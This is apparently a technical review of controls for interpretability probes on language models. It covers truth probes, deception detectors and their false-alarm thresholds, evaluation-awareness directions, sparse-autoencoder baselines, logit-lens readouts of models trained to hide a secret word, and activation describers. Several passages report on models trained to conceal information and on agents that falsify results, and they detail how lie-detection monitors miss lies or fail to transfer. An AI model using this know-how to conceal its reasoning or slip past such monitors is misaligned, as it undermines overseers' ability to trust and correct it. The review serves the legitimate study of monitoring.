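In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes with a third class, "neither", for statements that a model has no basis to accept or reject. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about which countries cities are in, what medicines are used for, and what words mean. The city set has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 "neither" ones, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. Half of the "neither" statements are negated.

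Their method, sAwMIL, uses multiple-instance learning, which trains on groups of items when only the group has a label. Here the group is a statement, and the items are the hidden states of its tokens. A statement labelled true should contain at least one token that carries the signal, but the researcher need not know which. The training has three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier to whole statements, so that it finds the most informative tokens in the positive ones.
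2. Relabel the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only if they belong to the part that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" qualifies.
3. Fit an ordinary linear classifier to the relabelled tokens.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this separately for true, false and neither, then combined the three scores $g_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad z_k=\alpha_k g_k+\beta_k$$

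where $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are fitted constants. They added conformal prediction, which uses held-out statements to learn how unusual a score is for each label. It then outputs every label for which the new score is not too unusual. The resulting set $C(x)$ contains the correct label $y$ with a chosen probability:

$$P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

A set with one label means the prediction is confident, a set with several labels means it is uncertain, and an empty set means the statement resembles none of the classes.

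Conformal prediction lets a two-class probe abstain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted a statement as neither true nor false unless it received exactly one label. The two-class probes still often confidently labelled statements of this third kind as true or false. Conformal prediction can't prevent this when a statement about an invented place, such as Staakess, gets the same score as an ordinary false statement. Its guarantee also covers only new statements drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so holding out only true and false statements gives no guarantee for statements about invented places. In a case study, two-class probes also confidently labelled words that came before a claim was complete, such as "the", "city" and "of".

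The three-class probes did substantially better, but unlike the two-class probes, they had been trained on "neither" statements. A plain three-class classifier on the last token performed about as well as sAwMIL on this test, so most of the gain probably came from adding the third class. sAwMIL did better when the classifiers read every token or were applied to a new domain. Asking the models directly was not a good substitute for probing, because they tended to give one answer too often, such as "false" for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct.

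Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, and concluded that models do not encode truth and falsehood on a single axis. This result is partly due to the design, because each direction separates one class from the other two. Three equally spaced groups would give a cosine of −0.5 between any two directions, whereas exact opposites have a cosine of −1. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether real true and false statements, taken alone, lie along one line.

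### Fictional, invented and random inputs compared

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) used the same domains to compare different kinds of neither statement, again on 16 models. It added statements about fictional things, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and random vectors with the same mean and variance as real hidden states. These vectors are not the hidden states of random words, so they can't replace the random-token row in the graded set.

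They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one kind of input that is neither true nor false as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of its classifications changed. The percentages appear to be shares of the factually true test statements, pooled over the models. The numbers in brackets are the counts of each kind of input in the dataset.

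| Domain | Invented relabelled | Fictional relabelled | Random vectors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% (1,752) | 1.1% (700) | 2.8% (795) |
| Medical uses | 12.2% (1,000) | 1.3% (804) | 4.2% (771) |
| Word meanings | 40.6% (3,500) | 8.2% (2,448) | 7.3% (1,095) |

Relabelling the invented statements moved the boundary most in every domain. Some of the difference comes from set size, since there are more invented statements than fictional ones, and in the word-meanings domain there are also more invented statements than true ones. Set size can't explain the medical result, though, because the invented and fictional sets there are similar in size, yet relabelling the invented statements changed about nine times as many verdicts.

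The distances between groups of hidden states also show that invented cities are a harder test than fictional ones such as Gotham City. The average distance from true statements about cities was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones, 1.37 for random vectors and 2.28 for fiction. A probe that passes only on fiction has therefore passed an easy control. Style may explain some of fiction's distance, because the letter pairs in fictional names differ from those in real names, while those in invented names are nearly the same.

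Nobody can prove that an invented name is absent from a model's training data. Dies and colleagues write that these names cannot have appeared there, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say only that a model is highly unlikely to have learned anything about them. The weaker wording is safer because one of the invented medicines, "Alumil", is also the name of a Greek aluminium company. Researchers can search for each name, discard those with matches, and repeat the test with a fresh list. Even an unused name may still suggest a region or language.

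The label "neither" is also debatable. If Norminsk does not exist, one can argue that "Norminsk is in France" is false and "Norminsk is not in France" is true. A probe that gives the first statement a low score isn't clearly wrong, so the researcher should report the scores for both statements rather than count either as an error.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use probes on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and interpret a "neither" verdict as suspended belief. That interpretation needs its own test, because a probe that learned the "neither" class from invented names may partly detect unfamiliar words. Testing the probe on real but obscure places, whose names a model has seen but whose countries it gets wrong, would help to separate suspended belief from unfamiliarity with the words.

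### False alarms on fiction and reasoning

Lie-detection probes often flag harmless content as deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests in which probes flagged fiction and role-play, and seemed to distinguish recalling facts from other tasks rather than honesty from lying. In an experiment with Mistral-7B, such a detector also fired on correct code and reasoning. Replacing "dollars" with an invented currency in a simple sum changed the detector's response.

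Natarajan and colleagues study a method that trains a probe on a model's hidden states as it processes the same statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The method leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe's input may include "The blue whale is the" but not the end of the sentence. These inputs contain nothing true or false, and the probe learns the effect of the instruction. Across 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements.

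In the Mistral experiment, adding fiction to the training data as an example of honesty stopped the probe's false alarms on fiction, but not those on code and reasoning. Researchers who fix a probe this way should therefore keep at least one kind of input with no relevant fact out of training and test the probe on it afterwards.

Whether flagging fiction counts as a false positive depends on what the probe is supposed to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that one could argue fictional text isn't false at all. Von Klinski and colleagues still counted their personas' false answers as lies, because users see the same falsehood either way. Even their improved probe did worst on personas from fictional worlds. Fictional statements can also be right or wrong within their story. "Smallville is in Kansas" is correct in the Superman stories, but "Smallville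 is in Virginia" is not. Researchers should decide how to label such cases before looking at the scores.

### Setting the threshold

A detector in use needs a cutoff, and researchers often set it so that 1% of ordinary, unrelated replies trigger an alarm. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, did this with replies from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The steps are simple:

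1. Run the model on the unrelated replies and score each reply exactly as in the real test.
2. Sort the scores and choose the cutoff that 1% of them exceed.
3. Keep that cutoff fixed and measure how many lies exceed it.

Small departures from this procedure can change the result. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they could reproduce its reported 96% detection rate only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The detector averages its scores over the tokens in a reply, but the code set the cutoff using individual token scores pooled across replies. When they based the cutoff on whole replies instead, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

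A small calibration set also makes the cutoff uncertain. If the researcher sets the cutoff at the fifth-highest of 500 scores, the true false-alarm rate could easily be from 0.3% to 2%.

AUROC doesn't reveal these problems because it uses no cutoff. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its hidden states for signs that an agent had falsified something. The AUROC was 0.979, but with a cutoff that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% only 18.9%. False alarms also add up over a long transcript. If they were independent and one was enough to flag a transcript, a 2% rate per turn would flag about a third of honest transcripts with 20 turns.

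A cutoff may also fail to transfer to a different kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief that the user is female. On these models, the re-implemented probe usually scored lies higher than honest replies, with a median AUROC of 0.75. But with the cutoff from everyday chat, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was only 0.52, barely better than chance.

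### When the target is rare

Even a correct 1% cutoff can produce mostly false alarms. If a share $\pi$ of replies are lies, the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of honest replies, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, a detector with the corrected detection rate of 73.2% catches about 73 of them, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest replies. So only 6.8% of the replies it flags are lies.

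This assumes that all honest replies resemble the calibration chat. Suppose instead that 5,000 of them are fiction and that the detector flags 20% of fiction, a made-up rate.

| Replies | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 73.2% | 73 |
| Ordinary honest replies | 94,900 | 1% | 949 |
| Fiction | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |

The share of alarms that are real falls to 3.6%, and fiction causes about half of the alarms although it makes up only 5% of the replies. The calibration set should therefore contain fiction, code and questions in the proportions expected in use, and the researcher should report the false-alarm rate for each.

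Ignoring the extra alarms on fiction, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.07% at the same detection rate for half of the alarms to be real. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 4,100 honest replies with no alarms. Testing a few hundred content-free inputs can reveal a serious problem but can't show that a detector is ready to search for rare lies.

### The empty-answer control

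An empty input can also distort a probe when researchers use it to build the direction. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared two ways of finding a direction for right answers to multiple-choice science questions. Each used 50 questions. For a question $Q$ with right answer $A^+$ and $K$ wrong answers $w$, the two differences are

$$d_{\text{empty}}=h(Q,A^+)-h(Q,\varnothing),\qquad d_{\text{wrong}}=h(Q,A^+)-\frac1K\sum_w h(Q,w)$$

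where $\varnothing$ is an empty answer and each hidden state is first scaled to length one. They averaged each difference over the questions and chose the answer whose hidden state projected furthest along the result. Guessing among four options gives 25%.

| Model | Log-probability of the answer | Right minus empty | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
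| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The subtraction explains the difference. In a simplified model, adding any answer shifts the hidden state by $p$, and a right answer adds $c$ where a wrong one subtracts it. The right-minus-empty direction is then $p+c$, and the right-minus-wrong direction is $2c$. After scaling both directions to length one, the right answer outscores a wrong one by

$$\frac{2(c\cdot p+\lVert c\rVert^2)}{\lVert p+c\rVert}\quad\text{and}\quad 2\lVert c\rVert$$

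respectively. If $p$ has length 10, $c$ has length 1 and they are at right angles, the gaps are about 0.2 and 2. The first direction mostly encodes that an answer is present, which is equally true of all four options, so small irrelevant differences between answers can swamp the signal.

The less useful direction was also more consistent. For Llama, its average was 43.4 times as large as the variation between questions, compared with 8.1 times for the right-minus-wrong direction. Consistency across examples is therefore not evidence that a direction encodes correctness.

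The result depends on the layer. At layer 12 of Llama's 16, the two directions had a cosine of about 0.99, and right minus empty scored 58.0%, compared with 53.2% for right minus wrong. This is consistent with the formula, because the empty-answer direction works well if $p$ and $c$ point the same way. But it contradicts Armstrong and colleagues' claim that right minus wrong did better in every configuration. The 26% and 45% come from the layer they selected on validation data.

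They also argued that hidden states contain more information about correctness than a model's output uses. The paper is now also listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests the opposite. The original comparison only weakly supported this claim, because the log-probability baseline scored each answer separately instead of showing the model all four options together. The case for subtracting wrong answers rather than empty ones does not depend on this claim.

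The same mistake with the Lyon probe would be to subtract the hidden state of "The city of Lyon is in" from that of "The city of Lyon is in France". The resulting direction would largely encode that the sentence names a country, so "The city of Lyon is in Peru" could score just as high.

### Prompts with the subject removed

To test a probe that predicts a city's country, a researcher can remove the city from the input and check what the probe still predicts. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) masked the subject in prompts that tested BERT's factual knowledge. BERT's predictions stayed similar to those it made with the subject present, so the rest of the prompt accounted for much of its apparent knowledge.

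For the city example, the researcher can run the probe on "this city" in place of each name and compute

$$g=\log p(\text{country}\mid\text{city named})-\log p(\text{country}\mid\text{city removed})$$

Suppose a probe that predicts a city's country gives the United States a probability of 0.60 when the input names Boise and 0.55 when it says only "this city". The probe is right about Boise, but the name barely changed the probability. If the probe gives France 0.60 for Lyon and 0.05 for "this city", the name made France 12 times as likely. A small gain doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because the probe's default answer, the one it gives for "this city", may happen to be correct. The researcher should therefore also report accuracy on the cities for which the default answer is wrong.

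## Controls for feature directions and other readouts

Some methods read hidden states without training on the items used to score them. A researcher can build a difference-of-means direction from one set of prompts and apply it unchanged to another, look for a ready-made feature that is active on true statements, or have a second language model describe a hidden state in words. Control tasks don't directly apply to these methods because there is no fitted probe to retrain on random labels. But the researcher still chooses the layer, the feature and the wording of the prompts, and each choice can raise the score, so the control is to repeat the whole procedure, including these choices, with the meaning removed.

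### The score to beat when reporting the best layer

A direction that has nothing to do with truth rarely scores exactly 0.5. Its AUROC on a finite test set varies by chance, and someone who reports the best of many layers picks out the luckiest one. Many studies also ignore the sign of the direction, since an AUROC of 0.4 separates the classes as well as one of 0.6. They report

$$T=\max_\ell\,\lvert\text{AUROC}_\ell-0.5\rvert$$

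where $\ell$ runs over the layers. Suppose the chance variation is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.05 at each of ten independent layers. The probability that all ten scores stay within $x$ standard deviations of 0.5 is $(2\Phi(x)-1)^{10}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest deviation then averages 1.88 standard deviations, so the floor is

$$0.5+1.88\times0.05\approx0.594$$

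About one in 20 meaningless directions would reach 0.64. Fixing the sign in advance lowers the floor to 0.577, and fixing both the sign and the layer lowers it to 0.5.

Neighbouring layers in a real model have similar hidden states, so they aren't independent. If ten layers behave like four independent ones, the floor is 0.573. Measuring the floor by running many meaningless directions through the same layers is safer than calculating it from the number of layers.

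Subtracting the layer-selection floor can leave a published result largely unchanged. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reanalysed a study by Chaudhary and colleagues of "evaluation awareness", a model's internal representation that it is being tested. The original study found that larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.60 across 15 models. The floor made up 30% of the median score but hardly changed with model size, so subtracting it lowered the correlation only to 0.56.

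### Removing the meaning from a direction

A stricter control also randomises the direction. Manek, in another study of evaluation awareness, built a direction from 204 questions, each with two versions that differed only in the answer letter. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the hidden states for the two versions of question $i$, the real direction is the average of $a_i-b_i$. Noël's content-free direction is

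$$d(s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,(a_i-b_i)$$

where each sign $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. The prompts, the pairing and the choice of layer stay the same. For the Lyon probe, this means subtracting the false statement from the true one for about half the cities and the true one from the false one for the rest.

Noël drew 200 sets of signs for each of four Qwen2.5 models, under two prompt formats. The average content-free direction reached 70% to 116% of the published value of $T$. Manek's released code contains both formats, with no record of which one produced the published numbers.

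| Model | Published $T$ | Content-free $T$, by format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.211 | 0.148 or 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.190 | 0.220 or 0.203 |

The published value was more than two standard deviations above the floor in only three of the eight comparisons, and no model passed under both formats. Noël also applied such floors to refusal, the tendency to turn down harmful requests. Three of the 11 combinations of model and concept passed.

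Sign flipping fails as a control when all the pairs differ in the same way. Write each difference as $D+e_i$, where $D$ is the part that all pairs share. Then

$$d(s)=\bar s\,D+\frac1n\sum_i s_ie_i$$

where $\bar s$ is the average sign. Both terms shrink at the same rate as the number of pairs grows, and AUROC ignores a direction's length. The flipped direction is therefore typically about as close to the real one as a direction built from a single pair. For Manek's pairs that similarity is low, with a cosine of 0.138, so little of the meaning survives. City statements from one template may be so alike that flipping only shortens or reverses the direction, which leaves $T$ unchanged. Flipping exactly half of the pairs makes $\bar s$ zero and removes $D$.

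Noël didn't test truth directions, but the results matter for them because researchers build many truth directions the same way, as a difference of means from prompts they chose.

### Why arbitrary directions can score well

Chance and layer selection don't fully explain floors this high. The scoring set for evaluation awareness contrasts synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests, and a bag-of-words classifier separates the two with an AUROC of 0.993. When classes differ in so many ways, most directions pick up part of the difference. If $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within a class, a random direction separates the classes by about $d'$ standard deviations, with

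$$d'^2\approx\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma},\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance over all dimensions. If the squared class difference is 6% of that total, $d'$ is about 0.25 and the AUROC is 0.57. Noël used measured values to predict an average of 0.570 at a single layer, and observed 0.599. The formula gives roughly the right size, but it doesn't predict which models have higher floors.

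Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method described earlier, has the same problem. Its loss is the same for a probe that gets every statement right and one that gets every statement wrong, so the standard evaluation reverses all of a probe's answers if its accuracy is below 50%. Under this rule, untrained probes with random weights average about 75% on some easy datasets. Trained probes do clearly better. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, a single probe for all datasets reaches about 92%. The benefit of training should therefore be measured from the random probes' score, not from 50%.

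Random directions should score much closer to 0.5 on the shuffled city statements. If they don't, the researcher should check the dataset before interpreting any direction.

### Different wordings give different directions

A researcher who builds a direction from prompts also has to choose their wording. Noël wrote six texts announcing an evaluation and six describing ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. For example, one evaluation text says that human supervisors are watching the session, and one ordinary-use text says that the model is midway through a job for a user. Every pair was used with the same tasks, so only the wording could make the 36 directions differ.

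Whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested depended on the wording of the texts. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and log model size was positive for 21 pairs of supervisor and ordinary-use texts and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Changing only the ordinary-use text moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a positive trend and Manek a negative one, and both values are within the range found across pairs.

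Because a correlation over four models could easily be noise, Noël recalculated each pair's trend on separate halves of the 400 scoring items. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the variation came from the wording rather than the items. Trends of both signs also appeared in the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 model families, although most were positive.

The directions also differed. Two directions from the same wording, built on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The contrast is partly due to the design. The same text surrounds every task, so even one task gives nearly the full direction. For Manek's more varied questions, the agreement between halves was 0.93. But the 0.37 average includes pairs of directions that share one of their two texts, and Noël's breakdown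 of the variance implies a cosine of about 0.27 for pairs that share neither. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the wordings do have something in common.

To work out how many wordings a comparison between models needs, Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing. It estimates how much of the variation in average scores reflects stable differences between models:

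$$R=\frac{M}{M+E},\qquad E=\frac{W}{k}+\frac{I}{n}+\frac{U}{kn}$$

$R$ is the generalizability coefficient, $M$ is the variance between models, and $E$ is the error, which shrinks as the number of wordings $k$ and the number of blocks of test items $n$ grow. Within the error, $W$ measures how much the ranking of models changes with the wording, $I$ measures how much it changes with the test items, and $U$ is the remainder. With one wording, the coefficient for the Qwen2.5 models was 0.018, compared with a conventional target of 0.80. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

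The number of wordings needed depends on how much the models really differ. If they differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine are enough. The variances measured on OLMo-2 give ten. An analysis that treats the two texts in each pair as separate choices requires 56 evaluation texts. These estimates are rough because they come from sets of four models, but each is far above the single wording that studies normally use. Someone comparing truth directions across models should build about ten, with different templates and instructions, and report every score.

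Technical details that papers leave out can matter as much as the wording. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published method, all consistent with its description. They differed in details such as whether to drop whitespace tokens, whether to shorten long prompts and how to encode line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single component.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

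A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without prompts or labels. Its encoder turns a hidden state $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction $d_j$ and adds up the results:

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_jd_j$$

The function $f$ sets most values to zero. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while limiting the number of active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then match one concept, such as "French cities".

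A large sparse autoencoder (SAE) has so many features that some will match a label by chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), for example, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. A feature that is active mainly on true statements is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents truth than it looks, even though nobody trained the feature on truth labels.

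Korznikov and colleagues tested what training adds by fixing parts of the SAE at random values. One version has random decoder directions. Another has a random encoder, so the inputs that activate each feature are random. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12, with an average of 160 active features.

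| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the features that best separate two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Causal editing swaps features between two entities, such as Paris and Tokyo. The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still associates it with French.

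Korznikov and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write a description of each feature and then use the description to predict which passages activate the feature. These predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs, and that good scores on the usual measures therefore don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

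Saying that the random versions "match" the fully trained SAE is too strong, because the paper's headline comparison picks the best random version separately for each measure, and no single version performs comparably on all of them. Across three model layers and several designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each version had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions perform equally well.

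The soft-frozen version is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as $0.8r+0.6u$, where training can choose any direction $u$ at right angles to $r$. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any real feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, which lowers the coefficient of $u$ to 0.31, the one-feature probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Much of the performance therefore doesn't depend on this freedom.

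The random encoder is the relevant control for detecting truth from feature activations, because the version with a random decoder still has a trained encoder, which can learn to respond to a concept. The fully trained SAE beat the random encoder by 8 points with one feature and by 12 with five. These margins are real but much smaller than the trained SAE's margin over 50%.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If SAEs trained on real hidden states behave the same way, they are likely to miss features for rarely mentioned facts. Failing to find a feature for Cusco would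 then be weak evidence that the model doesn't know where Cusco is.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another check is to train the SAE as usual, but on a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on versions of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in a passage had activated the feature. The AUROCs of these judgements were similar for trained and random models in many settings, especially for the larger models.

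The descriptions were not necessarily empty. Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. Random networks preserve the identity of words, as in the part-of-speech experiments, so an SAE can find features for single words. In the random models, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Such features are easy to describe, but they aren't evidence that the language model learned anything.

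Trained and random models differed in how many tokens activate a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, calculated from the share of the feature's total activation that falls on each token. A feature that responds only to "Lyon" has an entropy of zero. One that responds equally to "Lyon", "Lille", "Nice" and "Paris" has an entropy of 1.39 nats. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in random models features still responded to only one or a few tokens.

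The features from the noise inputs also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't enough. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions. A candidate truth feature should likewise respond to true statements about many cities, in several templates, rather than to a particular name or word.

### The logit lens and models with a secret word

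The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses directions from the language model itself. A model's last step compares the final hidden state with one direction for each token in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

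where $W_U$ contains the vocabulary directions and norm is the model's usual rescaling. For the Lyon example, the researcher would read the hidden state at "Lyon" and check how high "France" ranks. As with other fact probes, the comparison is the rank of "France" when the prompt names a different city or says only "this city".

To test such readouts, researchers need a model whose hidden knowledge they already know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about its own secret word but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to produce.

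The researchers asked each model for hints with ten different prompts. They averaged the logit-lens probabilities at layer 32 over the response and excluded every word the model had written. They also looked at the most active SAE features at that layer. As a baseline, another language model tried to guess the word from the hints alone.

| Method | Correct guesses over all prompts | Models with a correct guess in ten tries |
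|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word directly | 0% | 0% |
| Logit lens, top token | 16.5% | 35% |
| SAE, top feature | 12% | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 35% | 75% |
| SAE, top five features | 35% | 55% |
| Another model reading the hints | 54.5% | 95% |

The vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, so 16.5% is far above chance, and the secret word is clearly present in the hidden states. But a model given only the hints did much better, so the internal readouts revealed nothing that a reader couldn't have worked out from the output. Cywiński and colleagues expect internal readouts to compare more favorably when a model's answers reveal the secret less directly.

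The matching control is to apply the same readout to the model before it learned the secret. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave a smaller language model the readout's tokens or feature descriptions and measured whether these helped it guess a secret. They added two more kinds of secret, the user's gender and an instruction encoded in Base64, which writes data as letters and digits. Readouts from the secret-keeping models improved the guesses in most settings. The same readouts from the original models gave no benefit or made the guesses worse, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. This control rules out that the tokens came from the prompt or from the guesser's own preferences.

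The way researchers implant a secret in a model can make it unusually easy to read. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the hidden states towards the secret and made the internal readouts unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. For the final versions, they added ten times as much unrelated chat. On these versions, nearly all methods failed when prompts asked for the secret word directly, probably because a model can refuse without representing the word internally.

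### Descriptions of hidden states in words

Some newer methods use one language model (the describer) to answer questions about the hidden states of another (the target). Patchscopes inserts a hidden state from the target into the describer's processing, usually without extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describer on examples of hidden states with questions and answers. If the describer is given the target's hidden state at "Lyon" and answers "France", the answer could come from the target's knowledge, or the describer may have recovered only the word "Lyon" and supplied the country from its own knowledge.

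*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the describer the input text instead of the hidden states. It used six kinds of question from earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% correctly, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only baseline 64%. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. These questions therefore can't show whether a describer reports what the target knows.

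Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states. Answers from the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the questions, so the hidden states contain enough of the wording that the describer could answer by recovering the input text.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers made up people and their attributes, then trained the target on them but not the describer. LIT and Patchscopes got every question wrong. After the describer had also learned facts of this kind, LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35% over six attributes. With the same describer and a target that had never learned about these people, the averages were 27% and 37%, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

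Part of these scores probably comes from guessing, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Patchscopes also produces one answer for each layer at which the researcher inserts the hidden state, and the evaluation counts Patchscopes as correct if any of these answers contains the right one. This raises its score in the same way as reporting the best of many layers.

Training describers on more varied tasks helps. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, classification tasks and predicting the words before or after a hidden state. They then applied each describer to versions of its original model that had learned about 100 invented people. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for describers without this training, and 35% for Claude Haiku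 3.5. Because the prompt contained only a name and the describer had never learned the facts, the improvement is evidence that some of the target's knowledge reached the describer. But the target models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so the describers missed most of what they knew.

On the secret-word models, the describer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internal states. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the describer often answers even when its confidence is low. Wrong answers look the same as right ones, so a user needs to know its error rate on cases with known answers before relying on any single description.

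Longer descriptions have more room for invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied natural language autoencoders. In these systems one model describes a hidden state $h$ and a second model tries to reconstruct the state from the description $z$. The describer's reward is

$$r=-\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

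where $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction. Nothing in this reward requires the description to be true. A false detail earns credit if it helps the second model get closer to the hidden state.

Lek and colleagues had a language model split each description into claims and compare them with the text the target had read. In four released systems, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained three different wrong names. When the researchers trained their own versions on three models, unsupported claims and writing errors generally increased as reconstruction improved.

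The same descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. To test for more than the general topic, Lek and colleagues compared each description with one from a closely related text that has a different answer. For "Alice lent Bob a book", the related text might be "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured

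$$\log\frac{p(y\mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y\mid z_{\text{mismatched}})}$$

where $y$ is the correct answer to a question such as who lent the book. This difference rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 nats before the reconstruction training to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred training steps. At 2.4 nats, the right description makes the correct answer 11 times as probable as the wrong one does.

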